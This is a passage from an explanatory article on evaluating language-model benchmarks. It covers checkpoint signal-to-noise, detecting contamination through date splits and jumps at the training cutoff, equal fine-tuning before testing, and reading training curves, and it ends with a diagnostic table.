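This calculation is called paired because both models answered the same questions. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 points. Readers have to use this cruder figure when a leaderboard publishes only total scores, because counting the disagreements requires item-by-item results. Even with the paired method, the test would need about 4,300 items before a lead of 0.6 points exceeded the 95% margin.

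### Signal and noise between training checkpoints

Adding test items cannot remove the random variation that comes from training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters.

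They define two quantities for a benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / average score, over the last checkpoints of one training run

If 25 models score between 40% and 50%, and the last checkpoints of a typical run have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around similar scores, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. If the models instead score between 44.5% and 45.5%, the ratio is 2.

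Heineman and colleagues tested the ratio with models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each pair, they checked whether the collection that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model. This held more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio, and the ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often it held. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted that variation well.

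The school arithmetic problems in GSM8K had a ratio of only 1.2. Luck alone would typically separate the best and worst of 25 equally good models by about four standard deviations, so this ratio is no evidence of real differences. Accordingly, models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of the larger ones 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. When Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, the ratio rose to 7.0 and the success rate to 77%. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the same change raised the success rate from 68% to 95%. A flat accuracy curve can therefore hide steady progress on problems that small models cannot yet solve.

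Larger tests were not always better. A selection of 16 subjects from MMLU had a higher ratio than the whole exam and predicted the order correctly 2.6 percentage points more often. Faulty questions may be part of the reason, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is only modest evidence, because about seven of MMLU's 57 subjects would appear in both groups by chance.

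A high signal-to-noise ratio means that a benchmark separates models consistently, which an overfitted benchmark can also do. If contamination gives one model an extra 15 points, the signal goes up. The ratio helps to decide whether a difference is worth explaining, but explaining it still requires a comparison with fresh data.

### Splitting the items by date

Contamination can flatten the slope by raising recent models' scores on the old test. If the test items have dates, one can check for this by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

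Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench for this purpose. They collected 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 on the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded the date of each. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the model was released. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

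GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models showed no similar drop over the same months, which suggests that harder problems did not cause these drops. DeepSeek's drop also occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while its scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. Contamination is therefore the most likely explanation for DeepSeek's drop.

Without such comparisons, a drop after the cutoff shows little. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, asked five leading models to forecast events that all happened after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier events. A model's knowledge of the world goes out of date as events move further past its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that before-and-after scores alone cannot separate this effect from memorisation, no matter how many questions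 the test includes. A flat result doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a gain from memory could cancel out a difference in difficulty.

Their main remedy is to compare the model with a second one for which nothing changes at the first model's cutoff date. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from before its cutoff and 48% of later ones, while a comparison model that has seen neither group solves 50% and 45%. The later problems seem to be five points harder, so contamination would explain the other seven points of the first model's drop. This works only if difficulty and dates affect both models in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, one model looked contaminated, although a better-matched comparison had found nothing significant.

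They also looked for a sudden jump at the cutoff, since difficulty and general knowledge should change gradually. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's results relative to newer models were 9.0 points better just before its October 2023 cutoff than just after it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the jump was 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested. A jump at the cutoff is much stronger evidence than a drop somewhere in the series, though it is evidence only about the items near the cutoff, not the whole benchmark.

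In a separate experiment, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents but revealed the outcomes of events to only one. That copy's advantage was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. Contamination helps most where a model would otherwise fail, so an unexpected gain on hard old items is a reason to check their dates against those of the training data.

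Date splits stop working when the items are older than every model's cutoff. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems, the last from April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, so it has no unseen problems for a model with a later cutoff. For models with later items, the next step is to recalculate every old score on items published after the latest cutoff in the group and fit the line again. If contamination caused the flattening, the slope should rise.

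### Giving every model the same preparation

A date split does not detect training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had given models equal practice on MMLU and GSM8K before testing them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this method to 24 benchmarks and 61 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs on each benchmark's training set, chose the version that did best on validation data and then tested it.

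Without this preparation, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so 76% of model pairs had the same order on both. With it, τ rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between language-model benchmarks therefore came from unequal preparation rather than from models having different strengths.

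For base models, the ranking by perplexity on new text before any fine-tuning already matched the later benchmark rankings well (τ = 0.78). This suggests that fine-tuning revealed existing differences between the models, rather than creating the agreement by making them more alike. The result may not extend to the best current models, because the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large differences in size make models easier to rank.

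The method requires training data and access to the models' weights, which many commercial developers do not provide. The choice of practice data can also strongly affect the results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

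Their alternative first teaches the model the format through reinforcement learning on a single solved example. The model then trains on the test questions without their answers, earning a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. To check whether this caused overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

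Before this preparation, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the original model. Afterwards, the difference almost disappeared. A version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept its lead, so the method does not erase every difference.

Giving models equal preparation shows which would be best after adaptation, but someone who will use a model as it comes needs the original score. To diagnose a field, researchers can plot the prepared scores on both tests. If the recent models return to the earlier line, unequal preparation caused the flattening.

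Tuning models equally before the test may also improve incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, meaning some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. With equal tuning, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

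### Reading a training run

In the training loop, the optimised number is the training loss, and held-out data serves as the fresh test. After every epoch, a developer should record the training loss, validation loss and accuracy on held-out tasks.

If validation loss rises while accuracy keeps improving, as in the fine-tuning experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, a developer who relies on the model's probabilities should stop training, but one who needs only correct answers can continue. If validation loss and accuracy both get worse while training loss falls, the model has decoupled by either measure.

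Validation loss can also fall while accuracy stays flat. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40% still gets the question wrong if it assigns 50% to another answer, so flat accuracy does not prove that learning has stopped.

A single late rise in validation loss or fall in accuracy is not conclusive. If the average score of 30 checkpoints never changed, and their scores had independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, they would span about the 1.7-point range seen on ARC Challenge. The highest score would be about 0.8 points above the average, and the curve would seem to peak there and then decline. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces this noise. Heineman and colleagues found that, at almost any point in training, smoothed scores predicted the final ranking of models better than scores from single checkpoints.

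A real rise in loss may also be temporary, as in double descent, or may disappear with stronger weight decay. Before concluding that long training caused the rise, the developer should repeat the run from several random starting points, continue well past the rise and tune the weight decay again. The developer should then test the chosen version on a second held-out set, because picking the best epoch on the validation data inflates its score on that data.

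### Matching the evidence to a diagnosis

| Pattern of evidence | Form it indicates | What else could produce it | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope steady at one or above, including recent models | Neither | Harder fresh items that hide some overfitting | Convert the scores to the bell-curve scale, or split new items from the same source at random |
| Slope positive but below one, or shrinking | Diminishing returns | Wrong labels, a fresh test near its ceiling, or chance errors in closely bunched old scores | Check the labels, and add items and a wider range of models |
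| Slope positive overall but zero or negative for many recent models, with a narrow interval | Decoupling in the selection loop | Contamination, unequal preparation, or a dividing date chosen after seeing the plot | Split items by date, prepare all models equally, and test the next models against a line fixed in advance |
| Recent slope near zero, with a wide interval | Undecided | Too few models or items | Add both before giving a verdict |
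| Leaders within the paired margin of error on the old test | Neither; the benchmark may be saturated | A test too small or noisy to separate them | Use more items or a harder test of the same skill |
| A model's score drops at its own cutoff while comparison models stay level | Contamination, which may cause either form | A wrong cutoff date or a poorly matched comparison model | Try other dates, then refit the slope on later items only |
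| A lead disappears after equal preparation | Neither; the leader had trained on the test task | Practice that taught the weaker models the skill itself | Repeat with different practice data |
| Training loss falls, validation loss rises and accuracy holds or improves | Decoupling in loss only | A noisy accuracy measure | Check whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Training loss falls while validation loss and accuracy both get worse in several runs | Decoupling in the training loop | Double descent or weight decay that is too weak | Train for longer and tune the weight decay again |
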